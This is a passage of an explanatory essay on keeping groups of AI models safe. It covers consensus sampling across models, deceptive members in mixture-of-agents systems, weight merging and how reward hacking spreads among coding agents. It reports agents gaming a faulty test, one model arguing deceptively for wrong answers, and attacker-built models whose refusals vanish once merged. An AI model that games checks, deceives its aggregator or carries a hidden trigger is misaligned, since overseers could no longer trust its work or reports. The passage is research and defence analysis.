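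Arbitration by predicted outcome has a better record. *World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an arbiter that switches between learned policies during a run, using scores from simulated futures. Its gains exceeded those from an ideal choice of one policy per run, so switching within a run must have helped. Pooling policies from two datasets, one noisy, into a group of twelve never reduced performance. A weak policy does no harm as long as the simulation predicts its poor results. But a policy that exploits an error in the simulation could still be selected every time, and the tests included no policy designed to do this.

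### Sampling where models agree

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole answer, so several models can rate the same answer. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use this to combine k models, of which at least s are safe, without knowing which ones:

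1. Pick a model at random and let it produce an answer.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to that answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the mean of the s lowest values divided by the mean of all k.
4. If no answer passes in R rounds, abstain.

Suppose two of three models are safe. The unsafe model gives a harmful answer a probability of 0.5, and the other two give it 0.001, so the mean is about 0.167. If this answer is sampled, it passes with a probability of 0.001/0.167, or 0.6 per cent. An answer always passes if all three models give it the same probability.

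The guarantee follows from the acceptance rule. In any round, the chance of returning a particular answer equals the mean of its s lowest probabilities, which cannot exceed its mean probability under the s safe models. Over R rounds, the risk of an unsafe answer is therefore at most

R × the average risk of the s safest models.

This holds for any definition of "unsafe", so nobody has to list the unsafe answers or be able to recognise one.

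The drawback is abstention, which is less likely the more the safe models overlap. The overlap is the sum, over all answers, of the lowest probability any safe model gives each answer. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they have no answers in common. For three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Getting this limit below 1 per cent takes 44 rounds, but the risk can then be up to 44 times that of the safe models. That is acceptable if their risk is one in a million but useless if it is one in 50.

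Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images from three sources. Two were ordinary, and the third hid a made-up card number, invisible to viewers, in every image. A linear mixture would return such an image a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one.

| Rounds allowed | Abstained (%) | Returned a hidden number (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 0 |
| 2 | 23 | 0 |
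| 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

These zero failure rates come from only 30 prompts, so they are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 12 per cent. The unsafe source was also easy to detect because it gave its own images a probability of 1. The researchers call the experiment a sanity check.

The method suits yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers better than essays or long programs, because two safe models may phrase the same answer differently, and the overlap between their outputs can shrink exponentially with length. It fails if the models share a fault. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better against a hidden trigger planted in one model than against prompts that bypass the safety training of many models at once.

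*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that never abstains. It records how close earlier answers came to acceptance and excludes models that it identifies as unsafe for a task. Kalai and colleagues proved that their method has the best possible trade-off between risk and abstention among rules that use only the models' probabilities. A rule that always answers must therefore carry more risk or use additional information about which models are unsafe.

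### Answers that pass through another model

Most groups of language models exchange text rather than probabilities. In a mixture of agents, several models answer a question, a second layer reads their answers and writes improved ones, and a final model, the aggregator, combines those into one. The aggregator can weigh arguments, but nothing limits how much a single answer can influence it.

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, measured the effect of one deceptive member in a group of seven models, made up of two layers of three and an aggregator. The group answered 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. Only the first two layers could read the passages, and in the worst case each model saw only a part. The aggregator scored 37.9 per cent alone and 92.8 per cent with six truthful models. When one model in the second layer argued for a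 wrong answer, the score fell to 44.3 per cent.

This setup exaggerates both the benefit and the damage, because the truthful models had been told the correct answers and the aggregator had no passage to check claims against. On a benchmark of open questions, where the aggregator could use its own knowledge, one deceptive model still lowered the group's win rate against a reference model from 49.2 to 37.9 per cent, which erased the gain from using a group. Larger aggregators were more robust, though one with 405 billion parameters did little better than one with 70 billion. Defences that need no labelled examples of deception recovered most of the lost performance.

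The harm also depends on which layer the deceptive models are in. Three deceptive models did less harm in the second layer than in the first, because reading truthful answers made it harder for them to argue convincingly for a wrong one. When they ignored those answers, they did more harm in the second layer, which is closer to the aggregator.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) compares three team structures after some members become faulty. Performance fell by 5.5 per cent in hierarchical teams, where a higher-level model sees several versions of the same work, by 10.5 per cent in flat teams of equals, and by 23.7 per cent in linear teams, where each member passes its work to the next. The order was the same for two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and for two ways of introducing faults. Both models are old, so the order is more likely to hold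 for current systems than the percentages are. A supervisor makes a team more robust only if it can tell sound versions from faulty ones. Wolf and colleagues' aggregator also sat at the top of a hierarchy, but it could not check what it read.

### Averaging the models themselves

Developers can also merge models by averaging their weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The merged model takes no more computation to run than one of the originals. But averaging weights is different from averaging outputs. For example, a tiny network might multiply a danger signal by one weight and then by a second to get a braking command. A network with the weights 1 and 1 brakes correctly, and so does one with −1 and −1. Their average has the weights 0 and 0 and never brakes.

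The proof that an average of safe commands is safe therefore does not apply to merged models. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that an attacker can prepare models that refuse harmful requests individually but comply once merged. In tests across nine language models and four merging methods, the rate of harmful responses was up to 85.4 per cent. Developers therefore have to test the merged model as well as its parents.

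Merging can also weaken safety training without an attacker. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged models trained to follow instructions with their base models. As the base model's share rose, scores on a toxic-language test fell to about the base model's level, while scores on a hazardous-knowledge test hardly changed. The paper argues that any such merge is at least as safe as the base model, which is already public. Its two tests fit that claim but do not prove it, since the tiny network shows that a merge can do worse than both parents.

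According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), some methods merge only selected layers to preserve safety training. The same arithmetic that adds safety training to a model can subtract it. The survey describes merging medical models without weakening their safeguards as an open problem. Merging also leaves no separate members to compare, which rules out the median, voting and consensus sampling.

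### Cheating that spreads

All the rules so far treat the number of faulty members as fixed, but a sound member can become faulty during the task if members can read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents wrote programs that had to pass several tests, including a faulty one that no correct program could pass. An honest agent submitted correct code anyway or reported the fault, while a cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code to get past the faulty test.

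Agents working alone cheated in 7 per cent of cases. Teams shared a record of what each member had submitted and whether it had been accepted. In their first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents were given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

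Once the record contained a cheat, the label on it made a large difference. The table's last column shows how often one cheater in a group of five would end up in a majority, calculated from Vaid's rates and assuming the other four decided independently. The comparison is approximate because the rates come from different experiments.

| What the agents saw in the record | Agents who cheated (%) | Chance of a cheating majority in a group of five (%) |
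|---|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4 | 0.9 |
| A cheat rejected by an AI reviewer | 34 | 42 |
| A cheat accepted, then reversed by an audit | 68 | 90 |
| An accepted cheat | 94 | 99.9 |

A median or majority vote over five members is supposed to tolerate two faults, but here one fault can cause two more, which is enough to determine the result. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents learned from it how to pass the test. A robot's safety filter, by contrast, discards the commands it rejects. To get the same protection, a team of agents would have to keep rejected work out of the shared record, or have its members answer before they read one another's work.

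Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. Vaid set one agent in each network to cheat in every round and 64 to stay honest. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of cheating agents reached only 12 per cent.

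In smaller teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. A single warning reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. But warnings came too late once the record contained an accepted cheat, and 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. The habit also carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, where 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. It mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

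The choice of model can matter more than any of these factors. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Many of the other experiments, including those on networks, used a single model that cheated readily. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results are strong evidence that cheating can spread between agents, but they do not measure how often it starts in ordinary use.

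### What text lacks

Limits on each member's influence carry over from robots to language models wherever the outputs are numbers or probabilities. Both kinds of system also need a fallback for when every option has been ruled out. This is easier for language models, because they can usually abstain with little harm, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying. However, stopping can do more harm when a language model agent is halfway through a task such as moving a company's files.

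Barrier proofs have no counterpart for text, because nobody can compute a safety margin for a paragraph as an engineer can for a braking robot. The same instructions may be harmless to one reader and dangerous to another, and changing one word can reverse their meaning. Consensus sampling avoids this measurement by comparing models with one another, but it depends on some of them already being safe.

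Consensus sampling's guarantee also covers one answer at a time, so the risk adds up over repeated answers, whereas a forward-invariant set protects a robot for as long as it runs. With four rounds, for example, each answer can leak at most 2.3 bits of a secret, so 29 answers could be enough to reveal the 67-bit card number in the image test. Kalai and colleagues also note that some harms arise only from several interactions together, and a list of unsafe answers cannot describe those.

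Where an agent acts on something measurable, an engineer can still define a safe set. If several agents share a budget, the remaining balance works as a barrier function, and a filter can block any payment that exceeds it. The filter has to be applied at the shared account, because if agents check the balance separately, two of them could each see 100, each pay 60, and together overspend by 20.
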